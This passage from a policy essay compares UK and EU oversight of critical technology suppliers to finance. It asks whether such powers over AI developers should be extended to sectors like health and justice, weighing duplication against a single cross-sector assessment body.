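| Test | Whether a failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it | Effect of a large failure on financial services, importance of the firms that rely on the supplier, their reliance on it for critical work, and how easily they could replace it |
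| Powers | Information, investigations, binding rules | Information, inspections, recommendations |
| Designated | Nine by 17 November 2026 | 19 in November 2025 |

The European test explicitly includes how hard a supplier would be to replace, which matters for AI because switching models is easy for some tasks and slow for others. The powers are weaker, since a supplier can decline to follow a recommendation if it explains why, although national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using that supplier. If a supplier refuses to hand over information, the authorities can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for at most six months. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion a year, that is up to about €2.7 million a day, or €500 million in total.

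### Where the powers stop

Both regimes exist to protect finance. The British government's announcement of its first designations, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026), says oversight does not cover the companies' "wider operations".

A single model might write notes in hospitals, help courts prepare documents and answer customers' questions at two banks. The regulators would ask how its failure would affect the banks. If the effect would be small, the Treasury would not designate the developer, however many hospitals relied on the model. If the banks used it heavily and the Treasury did designate the developer, the regulators would still examine only the service to finance. A warning about a fault would go to the banks, but the regime would not require anyone to pass it to the hospitals.

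The hospitals would get some protection anyway. When one developer serves every customer from the same computers, better backup power or more careful testing of updates helps all of them, whoever demanded it. But a developer could instead satisfy the regulators by reserving computing capacity for banks. In a shortage, hospitals would then be worse off than if the regulators had never intervened.

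The wording of the law is slightly wider than its purpose. When the Treasury considers how important a supplier is to essential activities, it must include activities delivered "by any person", which could include a hospital. But the supplier's importance is only one factor in deciding whether the financial system is at risk.

### Extending the approach to other sectors

The best argument for extending these powers is that they apply to the supplier. Schwab and colleagues found that most binding duties on AI fall instead on the organisations that use it, buy it or offer it to the public. A hospital can prepare a backup, but it can't inspect a developer's computers or find out which other companies the developer relies on.

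In November 2025, British ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which included a power for regulators in sectors such as health and energy to designate critical suppliers. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August 2026 report that called on the US government to make AI a critical infrastructure sector of its own. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would be in charge of helping to protect models and data centres against attacks. That would give AI a lead agency in the United States, whereas no British department has the lead when a model fails. But the proposal centres on cyber threats, and the benefits Johnson describes are federal services and resources for the industry.

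The main drawback is duplication. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Bloomberg already answer to both the British and the EU financial authorities, and Bloomberg's European director responded to its British designation by asking for "a coherent global approach". If ten British sectors each copied the Treasury's regime, one cloud company could face ten sets of questions about the same data centres. Hacker and colleagues report that critics of EU digital law similarly fear that overlapping rules will produce repeated or conflicting risk assessments.

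Duplication would not solve the problem, because ten regulators could each approve a plan to move to the same substitute, as in the example of the three banks.

The financial test is also hard to copy. Financial supervisors have an explicit duty to protect stability, and long-established measures, such as banks' capital, help them judge whether it is under threat. Nobody has an equivalent measure for hospitals and courts together. A bank's collapse can also ruin other banks, whereas a court that loses its software doesn't bring down a hospital. This weakens the case for treating every sector like finance, but it is still worth looking at all of them together, because a failure at a shared supplier can stop the court and the hospital on the same day.

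A cheaper design would follow the division of work on space weather. A single body would assess each major supplier once for all sectors, examining what all customers share, such as data centres, updates and plans for shutting down a model. Sector regulators would add only what is particular to them, such as how long a hospital can manage without the service. The design would need a new legal test for which suppliers to assess, for example whether losing the supplier could interrupt essential services in several sectors. The list would also need to be short, as the Treasury intends its own to be, because a long one would spread a few specialists over many companies.

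Some sectors may not need even this much. If a hospital uses AI only to draft letters, a manual alternative costs much less than supervising the developer.

Officials don't need a new law to start finding out which sectors depend heavily on a supplier. The Treasury is already allowed to consult other departments before it designates a supplier, so it could ask the health and justice ministries how much they depend on each candidate and share the answers. The law doesn't require the Treasury to do this, and a ministry that reported a heavy dependence would still have no power over the supplier.
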